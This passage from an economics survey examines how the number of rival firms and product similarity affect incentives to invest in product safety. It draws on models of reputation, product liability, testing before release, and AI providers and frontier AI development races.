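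Undercutting destroys the premium in Kranton's model but not in Hörner's, because Hörner's customers take a price cut as a sign that the firm will stop making an effort. He focuses on prices that are already as low as they can be without removing the incentive, where such suspicion is easiest to justify. But he acknowledges that sophisticated customers might draw a different conclusion, for example that the firm expects more business later and so has more reason to be careful. Kranton's customers believe something close to this. Neither belief is irrational in its own setting, and it is hard to say which is more common among real customers.

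Hörner's argument also requires customers to be well informed and free to switch firms. In his model, they can see whether a firm has regular customers, which stops a firm with a poor record from charging the same prices as one with a good record. Vanin objects that buyers often do not know a seller's quality or who else buys from it. Even a small switching cost breaks the simple version of the argument, because customers who are almost certain that a firm is careful will not switch after one bad result. The incentive also weakens if customers will forgive a failure in return for a lower price. Hörner doubts that competition alone makes much difference where customers are poorly informed.

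He compares one firm with a great many, so his model can't show what happens as rivals arrive one at a time. It also gives a failed firm nothing to fall back on, as Kranton's model does.

### Three profits and the number of rivals

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, lets the fallback profit vary with competition. One firm secretly chooses between a safe and an unsafe product (he calls them high and low quality), and it faces n rivals whose products are always safe. Substitutability, σ, runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for the closest substitutes. The firms compete on quantity, meaning that they choose how much to sell and prices then settle at what customers will pay. If the firm is ever caught selling the unsafe product, customers expect its product to be unsafe forever.

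Let h be the quality of the safe product, l the quality of the unsafe one and c the extra cost of making each safe unit. The unsafe product costs nothing to make. Bar-Isaac's formulas look complicated, but all three profits can take the same form:

profit = ½ × (strength ÷ (2 + σn))².

Only the firm's strength differs:

- trusted and safe: h(1 − c)
- cheating while still trusted: h(1 + σcn/2)
- disgraced: l − σn(h(1 − c) − l)/(2 − σ), or zero if this is negative.

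Every new rival increases 2 + σn, which lowers all three profits. Entry also changes two of the strengths. A disgraced firm gets weaker because each rival offers a better product. A cheating firm gets stronger compared with an honest one because competition pushes the price closer to the cost of safety, which makes avoiding that cost a larger advantage.

The reputational condition is the same as before, except that the firm can now also increase its sales while it cheats:

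cheating profit − trusted profit ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (trusted profit − fallback profit).

In Bar-Isaac's main example of entry, h is 0.8, l is 0.77, c is 0.02, σ is 0.5 and δ is 0.51. He reports that the firm can commit to the safe product only if it has between 3 and 23 rivals, though his formulas give an upper limit of 25. The table shows the results for three market sizes, treating one unit of profit in the model as $1 billion.

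| $ million | 2 rivals | 5 rivals | 30 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted profit | 34.15 | 15.18 | 1.06 |
| Cheating profit | 36.27 | 16.60 | 1.46 |
| Fallback profit | 32.15 | 13.77 | 0.69 |
| One-time gain from cheating | 2.123 | 1.426 | 0.401 |
| Value today of later losses | 2.084 | 1.469 | 0.392 |
| Balance in favour of safety | −0.039 | +0.043 | −0.009 |

The firm would cheat with two rivals but stays safe with five, because the gain from cheating falls by more than the later losses from a scandal. When the number of rivals rises from two to five, the gain falls by 33% and the losses by 30%, a difference just large enough to change the firm's choice. The losses do grow relative to what the firm earns, from 6% of its trusted profit per period to 9%. This effect is weaker than in the small-town example, where the restaurant had more dollars to lose after two competitors opened.

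With thirty rivals, a trusted firm earns so little per unit that safety costs 35% of its margin, compared with 9% when it has five rivals. A cheating firm also sells 17% more than an honest firm, compared with 5% more when there are five rivals. As more rivals enter, these temptations eventually outweigh the harsher punishment.

The order follows from the formulas, not just from the choice of numbers. The term 2 + σn appears in all three profits, so it cancels out of the condition. After cancellation, the punishment grows by less with each new rival, and stops growing once a disgraced firm can sell nothing, while the temptation grows by more with each new rival. As rivals enter, the condition can therefore go from failing to holding and back to failing, but it can't hold for small and large numbers of rivals and fail in between.

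### How small the effect is

In the example with five rivals, the balance in favour of safety is $43,000, or 0.3% of profit, for a firm that earns about $15 million per period. In the model's units, the balance is about −0.00004 with two rivals, +0.00004 with five and −0.00001 with thirty. The effect is real, but a small mistake about the cost of safety could easily outweigh it.

For entry to turn an unsafe firm into a safe one, the firm's discount factor δ, which measures its patience, must also be between about 0.50 and 0.54. At 0.49, the firm cheats however many rivals it has. At 0.54, it is safe even as a monopolist, so entry can only do harm.

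Bar-Isaac points out that a firm might want more competition if this made its promises credible. For instance, a consultancy could let some of its partners leave and set up on their own. In his example, with h = 0.8, l = 0.71, c = 0.05 and σ = 0.6, the firm can't commit to high quality with three rivals but can with four, and it earns about 3% more as a result. However, this happens only if the discount factor δ is between 0.4296 and 0.4302, and no consultancy knows its discount factor that precisely.

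Some of this fragility comes from Bar-Isaac's assumption that customers don't become suspicious when a cheating firm sells more than an honest one would. If the firm had to keep its sales unchanged to avoid suspicion, it would gain less from cheating. In the main example, it would then stay safe with 3 to 51 rivals, a range about twice as wide as under the original assumption. It would still cheat with two rivals, so entry would still strengthen the incentive before weakening it.

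### Closer substitutes can reverse the effect more than once

In another example, Bar-Isaac fixes the number of rivals at five and varies only their similarity, σ, with h = 0.81, l = 0.63, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.485. The firm is safe if the products are unrelated. Calculating from the formulas, the condition for safety first fails when σ reaches about 0.07, holds again from about 0.61, and fails again above about 0.89.

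The cause is the fraction σ/(2 − σ) in the strength of a disgraced firm. This fraction rises slowly at first, so when products are still quite different, greater similarity increases the temptation more than it weakens a disgraced firm. The fraction then rises faster, and a disgraced firm loses strength twice as quickly, on average, between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 as between 0 and 0.5. For a while the punishment grows faster than the temptation, until the disgraced firm has little profit left to lose and the temptation again grows faster.

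Vanin's summary that quality survives when products are very different or very similar therefore needs a qualification. In this example, quality survives when products are fairly similar but fails when they are nearly identical. Even when products are fairly similar, the incentive is weak. At σ = 0.8, the balance in favour of safety is less than half a percent of the firm's trusted profit.

Similarity never strengthened the incentive to invest in safety in the example of the noodle bar and the taqueria, where the gain from skimping stayed the same or grew as the menus converged. In Bar-Isaac's model that gain can shrink, because honest and cheating firms both earn less as products become more alike. The effect of similarity depends on whether the gain from cheating or the loss from a scandal shrinks faster, which may differ between markets.

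### What happens if the rivals can cheat too

The rivals in these examples are always safe, which makes them ideal alternatives for disappointed customers. Bar-Isaac also considers a market in which every firm can cheat. After a scandal there, all firms might sell the unsafe product from then on. A disgraced firm would then be no worse than its rivals, and its strength would stay at l however many rivals it has.

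Entry then makes the punishment no harsher relative to trusted profit, but it still increases the relative temptation to cheat. The sufficient condition for every firm to stay safe therefore never becomes easier to meet as rivals enter or products become more alike. In the main example, it fails for every number of rivals. Safety may still be possible there, because some rivals might stay safe after one firm's scandal and make the punishment harsher. But the benefit of entry depends on the entrants being trustworthy, because more careless rivals give customers no better reason to leave a firm after its scandal.

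In either case, a firm would cheat if it had enough rivals, however patient it was. As n grows, an honest firm's profit falls towards zero, while a cheating firm's profit falls only to h²c²/8, because the cheating firm spends nothing on safety and can still sell at a price of about half the cost of safety.

Competition can also weaken the incentive at first and restore it later, as people sometimes describe the relationship, but Bar-Isaac's example of this depends on an extra assumption. He supposes that firms get a fixed benefit from staying honest that doesn't depend on their profits in this market, such as pride in their work or a better reputation for their other products. In one case, with this benefit set at 0.017, every firm can be safe with up to 8 rivals, safety is impossible with 15 to 53, and it becomes possible again by 60. By then, the gain from cheating has fallen below the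 fixed benefit and the later losses combined.

That benefit is more than five times what a trusted firm earns per period when it has sixty rivals. A conglomerate protecting its name in other markets might have that much at stake, but a single-product firm probably doesn't. Without such a benefit, if entry strengthens the incentive in this model, it usually does so before weakening it.

### Other routes to the same pattern

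Dana and Fong (2011), in *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, also find that quality can be easiest to sustain with a moderate number of firms, but for a different reason. In their model, firms choose prices and quality repeatedly, and a few firms may keep prices high without an explicit agreement because each fears a price war. A firm that cheats its customers can then lose both its reputation and the high prices. A monopolist has no such arrangement to lose, and a large number of firms would struggle to maintain one, so oligopolies can sometimes sustain high quality when monopolies and competitive markets cannot.

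This fits Kranton's argument about guilds, since in both cases limits on price competition protect quality. It is uncomfortable for competition authorities, because the same arrangement raises prices for customers. Bar-Isaac excludes collusion from his model, so his result is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on collusion. In a related result outside the study of quality, *When Does Competition Foster Commitment?* finds that tougher competition can help a firm commit to a focused strategy by making diversification less profitable. In both settings, competition can make a promise more credible by making the alternative worse.

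*Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) also separates the effects, by removing price competition. An outside authority fixes the price, as often happens in healthcare and public procurement. Buyers see an imperfect signal of each product's quality before they buy, and choose the product with the best signal if that signal is good enough. A seller that cuts quality is less likely to have the best signal when it has many rivals, so competition reduces the gain from cutting quality. Moderate competition lets buyers safely accept weaker signals and so trade more often, while stronger competition improves quality.

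This result doesn't involve a loss of reputation, because buyers learn something before paying. But it helps explain Kranton's pessimism, which comes from price competition. If firms can't compete on price, an additional seller can increase trust without reducing the premium.

Even this favourable result depends on safety having a cost per unit. Wolitzky notes that if the cost of quality is fixed instead, quality must fall to zero as the number of active sellers grows without limit.

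Entry also stops strengthening the incentive in Bar-Isaac's model if safety is a fixed cost in every period, as much product testing is, and doesn't affect the cost of making another unit. A cheating firm then has no reason to change its sales. It saves the fixed cost once, and in every later period it loses the difference between its trusted profit, after paying for safety, and its fallback profit. The most it will pay per period to stay safe is δ times the difference between its trusted profit before the safety cost and its fallback profit. With h, l, σ and δ as in the main example, this is $2.2 million with two rivals, $1.5 million with five and $0.4 million with thirty. It falls with every new entrant, whatever the values of h, l and σ, because fallback profit never falls enough to offset the fall in trusted profit.

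## Competing through safety that buyers can see

Before Los Angeles restaurants had to post their hygiene grades, a noodle bar that kept its kitchen clean gained mainly by avoiding a scandal later. Once grades were posted, an A could win it diners that same evening from a taqueria with a B. Safety that buyers can't see can also pay off immediately if the firm bears the cost of accidents, for example because the law makes it compensate victims. In both cases, the firm has a reason to invest besides its reputation, and competition affects that reason differently from the incentive to protect a reputation.

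### When competition makes no difference

The traditional economic analysis of product liability found that competition had no effect on safety. In *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (2016) explain the reasoning, which applies when safety adds to the cost of every unit and every unit carries the same risk.

Suppose a pressure cooker with no safety features does $6 of expected harm. Spending $1, $2 or $3 per cooker on safety cuts the harm to $3, $1.50 or $1. The total cost of safety and harm is $6 per cooker with no spending, and $4, $3.50 or $4 at the three levels of spending, so $2 is the best amount to spend. Under strict liability, where the firm must pay for all the harm its product does, the firm bears the whole $3.50. If it pays for none of the harm, customers who can see how safe the cooker is will deduct the expected harm from what they are willing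 to pay, so the firm bears it through a lower price. A monopolist that sells a million cookers and a small firm that sells ten thousand have the same costs per cooker, so both spend $2. Competition changes the price of cookers and how many people buy them, but not how safe they are. If this were always true, courts could judge safety without considering competition, and competition authorities would have no need to consider safety.

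Without liability, the argument holds only if customers can see safety and judge it correctly. If they noticed only half of the expected harm, the firm would do best to spend $1. Strict liability removes this problem because the firm pays for the harm whatever its customers believe.

The result also fails if harm grows faster than consumption. A firm that sells less to each customer then does less harm per unit and has less reason to take care. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a buffet where the beef, chicken and vegetables each carry their own germs. As more firms supply the buffet, each takes less care, but diners also spread their risk over more dishes. Eating a wider range of species doesn't help with mercury in fish, because the harm depends on the total amount a person eats.

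### What changes when safety is a fixed cost

The more important exception is safety that a firm pays for once, because a smaller firm spreads the cost over fewer sales. If a better valve cost $1 million to develop and prevented 50 cents of expected harm per cooker, a monopolist selling 3 million cookers would develop it, but five firms selling 1 million each would not, even though total sales were higher.

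*Product Liability Influences Incentives for Horizontal Mergers* (Cosnita-Langlais, Friehe and Langlais, 2024) uses a model that isolates this effect of size. The cost of making a product safer doesn't depend on how much the firm sells, and it rises more steeply as safety increases. Each firm sets its output without being able to react to its rivals' safety. The safety of each firm's product is then proportional to the firm's sales. Under strict liability, the model's formulas imply that a merger that reduces four firms to three raises the safety of every remaining product by between a quarter and a third. The law can also affect the number of firms, because strict liability gives firms a stronger reason to merge than no liability does when customers underestimate a product's risk.

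### Smaller sales and business stealing

A firm's rivals can often see how safe its product is and adjust their plans. In *Markets, Torts and Social Inefficiency*, Daughety and Reinganum have each firm first choose how safe to make its product, at a cost that doesn't depend on how much it sells. The firms then see one another's choices and decide how much to sell. A safer product may cost more to make, but up to a point it lowers the full cost of each unit, which also includes expected harm and legal costs.

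A lower full cost helps the firm in two ways. The firm earns more on each unit it sells, though this gain is smaller for a firm with small sales. Its rivals also sell less when they face a stronger competitor, which lets the firm charge a higher price. This second gain, business stealing, grows as products become closer substitutes.

Suppose two firms sell identical products and one of them lowers its full cost by $1 per unit. It gains $1 on every unit, and its rival cuts output enough to raise the firm's price by another 33 cents, for a total gain of $1.33 per unit. With five firms, the rivals' response is worth 67 cents. That response is never worth more than $1, however many rivals there are, while each firm's sales keep shrinking as more firms enter. Entry therefore always reduces safety in this model, whereas it can at first strengthen the incentive to invest when safety is hidden.

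If n is the number of firms and γ is substitutability, again measured from 0 to 1, the incentive to invest is proportional to

2(2 + γ(n − 2)) / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(n − 1))²].

The table splits this number into its two parts. The last column gives the corresponding number for a planner who wants the best result for society.

| Firms | Substitutability γ | From the firm's own sales | From business stealing | Total incentive | Planner's incentive |
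|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.047 | 0.422 | 0.516 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.271 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.278 | 0.194 |

When products are unrelated, each firm is a monopolist in its own market and the incentive to invest in safety is 0.5. As products become more alike, each firm sells less and safety falls. Eventually business stealing grows fast enough to outweigh the loss of sales, and safety rises again. Safety never returns to the monopoly level, so the U-shape is lopsided.

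Two firms regain 29% of the lost incentive by the time their products are identical, while five firms regain 3% and ten firms less than 1%. With more firms, the recovery also starts at a higher substitutability, rising from 0.67 with two firms to 0.82 with five and 0.90 with ten. In a market with many firms, greater similarity therefore reduces safety over almost the whole range. How much safety changes in response to the incentive depends on how quickly the returns to safety spending diminish.

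In this model, business stealing motivates firms to invest in safety only if rivals can see a firm's safety before they decide how much to sell. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Baumann and Friehe in which neither rivals nor customers can see it, so this motive disappears and firms invest too little. A court could correct this by multiplying the compensation that firms pay by 1 + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of firms. The multiplier is 1.33 for two firms and 1.17 for five.

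### Too little safety or too much

The planner in the table can set safety but must accept the number of firms and how much they choose to sell. Daughety and Reinganum chose this limit because a court is in a similar position when it decides whether a product was safe enough. The planner counts customers' gains from a safer product, which firms partly ignore, but doesn't count sales taken from a rival as a gain.

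By this standard, firms invest too little when their products are very different. When there are more than two firms and their products are close enough substitutes, they invest too much. Overinvestment begins above a substitutability of 0.78 for three firms, 0.59 for five and 0.42 for ten. Two firms invest too little unless their products are identical, in which case they invest the right amount.

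Crowded markets don't necessarily have safer products. Five firms with identical products have a total incentive of 0.278, which is too much by the model's standard, while a monopolist's incentive of 0.5 is too little. The standard falls as firms enter because each firm pays separately for its own safety work. In the pressure cooker example, five separate valve designs would cost $5 million and prevent $2.5 million of harm. It would be better for one firm to develop the valve and share it with the rest, but the model doesn't include this option.

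A court could correct firms' choices by fining them for falling short of the level of safety a planner would choose. For unrelated products, each additional bit of safety would have to reduce the fine by a third of what it costs the firm. For five firms with identical products, the court would instead have to raise the cost of safety by 43%. Daughety and Reinganum admit that it is "somewhat incongruous" to imagine courts punishing products for being too safe.

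### When rivals respond with price cuts

The case for business stealing depends on rivals producing less when a firm makes its product safer. That is plausible if they have to commit to output in advance, but firms that can serve every customer are more likely to respond by cutting prices. Daughety and Reinganum warn that this makes investing in safety less profitable, so underinvestment may be even more likely when firms compete on price.

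If the noodle bar visibly improves its hygiene, making its meals worth 10 cents more to diners net of the improvement's cost, it gains only about 3 cents per diner in the market. It would gain about 5 cents if the taqueria's price stayed the same, but the taqueria cuts its price. The gain is almost the same whether the mismatch cost t is $4 or $1, so in this example greater similarity between the restaurants has little effect on the incentive to make a small improvement.

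A large improvement, by contrast, can be worth more when products are more similar. An advantage of $3 per meal is worth $1.13 per diner in the market when t is $4, but $1.50 when t is $1, because the noodle bar then takes all the taqueria's customers. If products are very similar, a firm may therefore want either to get far ahead or to save its money. Daughety and Reinganum find that when firms compete on price and products are close enough substitutes, there is no stable outcome unless firms choose their safety partly at random. The clear U-shape comes from the model in which firms choose quantities instead.

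### When nobody can change the price

In Wolitzky's model, prices are fixed, so rivals can't respond with price cuts. More sellers lead first to more trade and then to better quality. A numerical example shows how large each effect can be.

Suppose an insurer pays any repairer $100 for a home repair. Customers get an imperfect impression of each repairer's work before they choose. If one of two equally good repairers doubles its quality, its chance of making the better impression rises from a half to two thirds. The cost of a job rises with the square of its quality, and customers want a repair only if the repairer spends at least $22 on it. The results below use one of the signal patterns that Wolitzky allows.

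| Repairers | Spending on quality per job | Customers who go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22 | 65% |
| 2 | $22 | 96% |
| 3 | $25 | 100% |
| 5 | $29 | 100% |
| 10 | $31 | 100% |

A lone repairer would do poor work if it were sure of getting the job. To prevent this, customers have to turn it away whenever it makes a bad impression, even though in equilibrium its work is good enough and the bad impression is due to bad luck. With a second repairer, customers can be much less strict, and with three they no longer have to turn anyone away. Entry beyond the third repairer improves quality instead.

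Repairers as a group also benefit from the first stage. Their joint profit per customer rises from $51 to $75 when the second repairer arrives, then falls to $71 with five. Customers gain nothing until quality rises above the minimum they would accept. A regulator looking only at the quality of completed repairs would see no benefit from the second repairer, even though many more customers can get a repair.

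As in the valve example, entry has the opposite effect if each repairer pays for quality once, in training or equipment. If customers always choose the repairer who makes the best impression, each repairer's spending, divided by the number of customers in the market, falls from $12.50 with two repairers to $8 with five and $4.50 with ten. Hospitals often face fixed prices but pay for safety in both ways, so the theory doesn't give a single prediction even for them.

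### Novelty as well as safety

Companies also compete by offering new features, which can strengthen their incentive to invest in safety rather than crowd it out. Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation*, model firms that invest in both novelty and safety before deciding how much to sell. Both investments are fixed costs and attract customers. A more novel product sells more units, which makes safety more valuable, and vice versa.

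In the paper's main case, novelty and safety both fall as more firms enter, and both fall and then rise as products become closer substitutes. The incentive term in the table for two and five firms drives these results. A firm that expects to sell less therefore cuts back on both kinds of research rather than trading safety for novelty.

This result holds only if novelty doesn't make safety research much more expensive. If it does, Lin and Zhang's formulas can give the opposite result, in which entry discourages novelty so much that products become safer. Some markets are probably like this, since an unfamiliar design can be harder to test, but the paper doesn't measure how strong the conflict between novelty and safety usually is.

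Stricter liability makes products safer in this model, but it can reduce novelty if research into safety conflicts with research into novelty. A weaker conflict is enough to cause this in a competitive market. With five firms and a substitutability of 0.8, the conflict needs to be only about half as strong as it would for a monopolist. Stricter liability also improves safety less as the number of firms grows, so it is poorly suited to making up for lower safety spending in crowded markets, where it may also reduce innovation more.

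Lin and Zhang show that if safety and innovation conflict strongly enough, a monopolist's customers lose more from less innovative products than they gain from safer ones. They would be better off with less liability, even though liability is meant to protect them.

### When the victims are not customers

Customers can refuse to pay as much for a dangerous product, but bystanders have no such influence on the firm. Daughety and Reinganum extend their model to third-party harm by assuming that each unit sold puts a certain number of bystanders at risk. A firm takes bystanders' losses into account only as far as it expects to compensate them.

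The main example is a petrol station. A stronger underground tank protects neighbours whose water a leak would pollute. Lawsuits against the oil company Conoco concerned leaks from station tanks near about fifty communities in the United States. But a stronger tank does little for drivers, so they have little reason to choose a station for its tank, even if they could see it. Competition for drivers may therefore do little to make stations safer, although the earlier model might suggest that stations invest plenty in safety, because there are many of them and they sell almost identical products.

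When third-party harm is added, safety still falls as more firms enter, and it still falls and then rises as products become more similar, with the same turning points. But the added harm does affect whether firms invest enough. If the fixed cost of safety is negligible and bystanders receive less than full compensation, firms always invest too little, however many there are and however similar their products.

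A firm whose product endangers more bystanders has more reason to invest in safety only if the investment reduces its total bill for compensating them. Suppose a 10% increase in safety spending cuts the bill per unit by 8% and raises sales by 2%. The total bill falls by about 6%, so the firm has more reason to invest when its product puts more people at risk. If the same spending cuts the bill per unit by only 1% but raises sales by 3%, the total rises by about 2%. The firm then invests less and sells less when its product puts more people at risk.

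A drug can fall into the second category. Some people have argued that the sleeping pill Halcion occasionally caused paranoid reactions that led to homicide. If the maker can reduce the pill's ordinary side effects but doesn't understand this rare one, making the pill safer for patients will increase sales without making it much safer for anyone else. Even the planner might then prefer the maker to invest less in safety, because the planner has no other way to limit sales.

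These differences matter for proposals to cap the damages courts award. If customers can judge a product's safety and the market has many close substitutes, a cap may save legal costs without leaving safety too low. A cap is more dangerous when outsiders are the main victims. Daughety and Reinganum therefore suggest capping only customers' claims. When a product can harm both groups, this would at least preserve the part of the incentive that comes from harm to outsiders.

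### One AI provider and many business customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies the quantity model to AI. One company provides a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose goodwill or have to pay a fine. Safety therefore lowers the agency's costs, whether or not travellers can see it in advance.

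The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training, using data more relevant to travel, before they compete for customers. More data make accidents less likely, but with diminishing returns.

An agency's incentive to invest is given by the same term as before, with Tsoy writing m for the number of agencies. Daughety and Reinganum's formula matches his when one of their demand parameters, β, equals 1. The agencies' own demand for safety therefore falls as more agencies enter, and it has the same U-shape in substitutability. Lin and Zhang also get this formula, but the three papers aren't independent evidence because they all assume the same kind of demand and competition in quantities.

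Competition still makes agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because part of each agency's gain comes at the others' expense. With five agencies and a substitutability of 0.8, the incentive is 0.271, compared with 0.074 if they chose their safety investments together. The comparison with market welfare, which adds customers' benefits to profits, is less extreme. Agencies invest more than the welfare-maximising level if γ²(m − 1) + γ exceeds 2, the same threshold that Daughety and Reinganum found.

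The provider, by contrast, earns a higher return on safety training as more agencies join the market, because the same training serves every agency and the provider's fees depend on how much the model is worth to each one. Up to a point, the agencies respond by cutting their own training by exactly as much as the provider adds.

The next table uses Tsoy's formulas with a substitutability of 0.5 and a subscription fee. It assumes that accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, and that the provider's data count only as the square root of their number because they are less relevant to travel. The other costs are set so that each of two agencies wants about 100 units of data.

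| Agencies | Provider's contribution | Each agency's own contribution | Total safety data behind each chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 89 | 101 |
| 5 | 30 | 54 | 84 |
| 10 | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| 20 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| 40 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

With ten agencies or fewer, the agencies determine the total amount of training, and they want less of it as their sales shrink. The provider's growing contribution only replaces theirs. With twenty agencies, only the provider still trains the model, so the total rises with each new agency. The recovery is weak in this example because total sales grow little once the market is crowded. Even with an unlimited number of agencies, the total would level off at about 73. If costs were different, the provider could do all the training from the start, and entry would never reduce the total.

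The right-hand end of this pattern, where the recovery appears, also deserves less trust because the model's central assumption is hardest to satisfy there. To get a simple formula, Tsoy assumes that using the LLM doesn't let one agency drive out the rest. This requires the agency's cost saving and the penalty for poor safety to both be small compared with its ordinary profit margin. The limit gets tighter as the number of agencies grows. With a substitutability of 0.5, it is about ten times as tight for forty agencies as for two.

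Closer substitution between agencies doesn't necessarily lead the provider to invest more in safety either. If agencies pay a subscription, the provider's investment can follow the same U-shape as theirs. If they pay for each token (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the provider invests less as the agencies' services become more alike. A charge per token also raises the cost of serving each traveller, so agencies use the model less. Tsoy finds that subscriptions give the provider higher profits and a stronger incentive to invest in safety.

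The provider may still invest too little under either kind of fee, because it pays the full cost of its safety training but shares the benefit with the agencies and their customers. All the agencies might gain by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately and cannot commit the others to pay. A subsidy or a minimum safety standard could partly correct this underinvestment. In the model, a minimum standard never reduces total safety as long as everyone stays in the market, but a very strict one could make agencies abandon the LLM or make the provider leave.

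Tsoy restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The model has only one provider, so it can't show how competition between AI developers affects safety. It also leaves out cases where AI drives firms out of a market, though businesses may be in the greatest hurry to adopt AI in those cases.

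Harm to outsiders enters the model only if it costs the agencies something, for example through fines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims may not be customers of the company whose AI model produced the images.

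## Releasing a product before testing is finished

Safety testing takes time as well as money. While a firm tests a product, a rival that has already launched can sell to the firm's customers, so the firm might release the product early even if the testing cost nothing.

Suppose a maker of pressure cookers has just finished designing a new model. Without testing, the cooker would certainly have a dangerous fault. Each week of testing removes about 18% of the remaining risk, so after T weeks the chance of failure is e^(−aT), where a is 0.2. A failure would cost the firm R, which includes recalls, compensation and lost future sales, and each week of delay loses it s to rivals. The expected cost of launching after T weeks is

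R × e^(−aT) + s × T.

More testing lowers the expected cost of a failure by aR × e^(−aT) per week, and this benefit shrinks as the remaining risk falls. The firm should launch when the benefit has fallen to s, which happens at

T = ln(aR/s)/a.

By then the chance of failure is s/(aR).

| Cost of a week's delay, s ($ million) | Cost of a failure, R ($ million) | Best testing time (weeks) | Chance of failure at launch |
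|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 11.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 100 | 8.0 | 20% |
| 4 | 50 | 4.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 250 | 12.6 | 8% |

Doubling the cost of delay or halving the cost of a failure shortens testing by three and a half weeks and doubles the chance of failure.

Closer substitutes can raise s and lower R. A cook is less likely to wait for this cooker if the shops already sell a nearly identical one, so s rises. Closer substitutes also reduce the firm's margin, and therefore the future profit it would lose after a failure, so R can fall. Together these changes could move the firm from the top row of the table to the third. Compensation and recall costs don't shrink with the margin, so legal liability limits how far R can fall.

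More rivals may not have the same effect. If entry halves the firm's sales, it halves both R and s, and the best testing time stays at 11.5 weeks. But if $500,000 of the $2 million weekly cost goes to running the tests, that part stays the same and the best time falls to 10.4 weeks. The chance that a rival launches first has a larger effect. If each rival has a 2% chance of launching each week, and losing the race costs the firm $50 million, delay costs about $2 million a week with two rivals and $4 million with four.

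A short testing period doesn't prove that a firm is careless, though. If better methods doubled a to 0.4 in the second row, the firm would test for 5.8 weeks instead of 8.0, but the chance of failure would still fall from 20% to 10%.

### When competition makes a firm wait

The last row of the table shows how the result can reverse. The cost of delay has doubled from $2 million to $4 million, but the cost of a failure has risen from $100 million to $250 million, so the firm tests for longer than it did at the start. The cost of a failure could rise this much if customers who once had to put up with a faulty cooker can now switch to a good one. Whether competition leads the firm to test for longer depends on whether it raises R by a larger proportion than s.

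Delay can also cost less than it seems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition could push AI companies to neglect safety if moving first gives them at least a moderate advantage. Late entrants can copy the front-runner's research, learn what customers want and find out what regulators will allow. If these benefits cut the cost of delay to $1 million a week, a firm facing a $100 million failure would test for 15 weeks.

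Late entrants can learn from other firms' accidents too, and they learn more when the products are alike. A recall of a rival's cooker is much more useful to a firm that uses the same valve than to one with a different design. Similarity therefore makes waiting more informative as well as more expensive. Some firm still has to release first, and its customers are exposed to the faults that later entrants learn from.

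The size of the lead also matters. Askell and colleagues cite work on races in which firms compete indefinitely to stay ahead. A leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when the runner-up is far behind. Two firms can sell very similar products even when one is years ahead in what it can build next.

### Races in which one failure hurts everyone

In the cooker example, the firm that launches too early bears the loss from the failure. Several economists have recently modelled AI races in which a failure by any one firm would ruin them all.

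Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

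In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's school of public policy, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a firm $100 billion, and winning safely would earn it $60 billion. If the firm races, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, and if none occurs, it has a 50% chance of winning, so it expects to lose $9 billion. If it drops out, the risk of catastrophe falls to 25%, but it now expects to lose $25 billion. It would prefer that nobody raced, but dropping out wouldn't stop the other firms.

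Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the rush to develop frontier AI comes from the commercial prize and how much from the fact that firms share the danger. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety before the most dangerous stage, but it also lets rivals get ahead.

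A lab will delay release by another month only if the delay removes enough danger. If one rule bound every lab, the month would have to lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by 0.25 percentage points to make up for the discounted profit lost by waiting. With three competing labs, the required reduction is 8.25 points. Of the 8-point difference, half a point arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own work creates, and the other 7.5 points arise because releasing earlier gives a lab a better chance of winning the prize.

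| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| One rule for every lab | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

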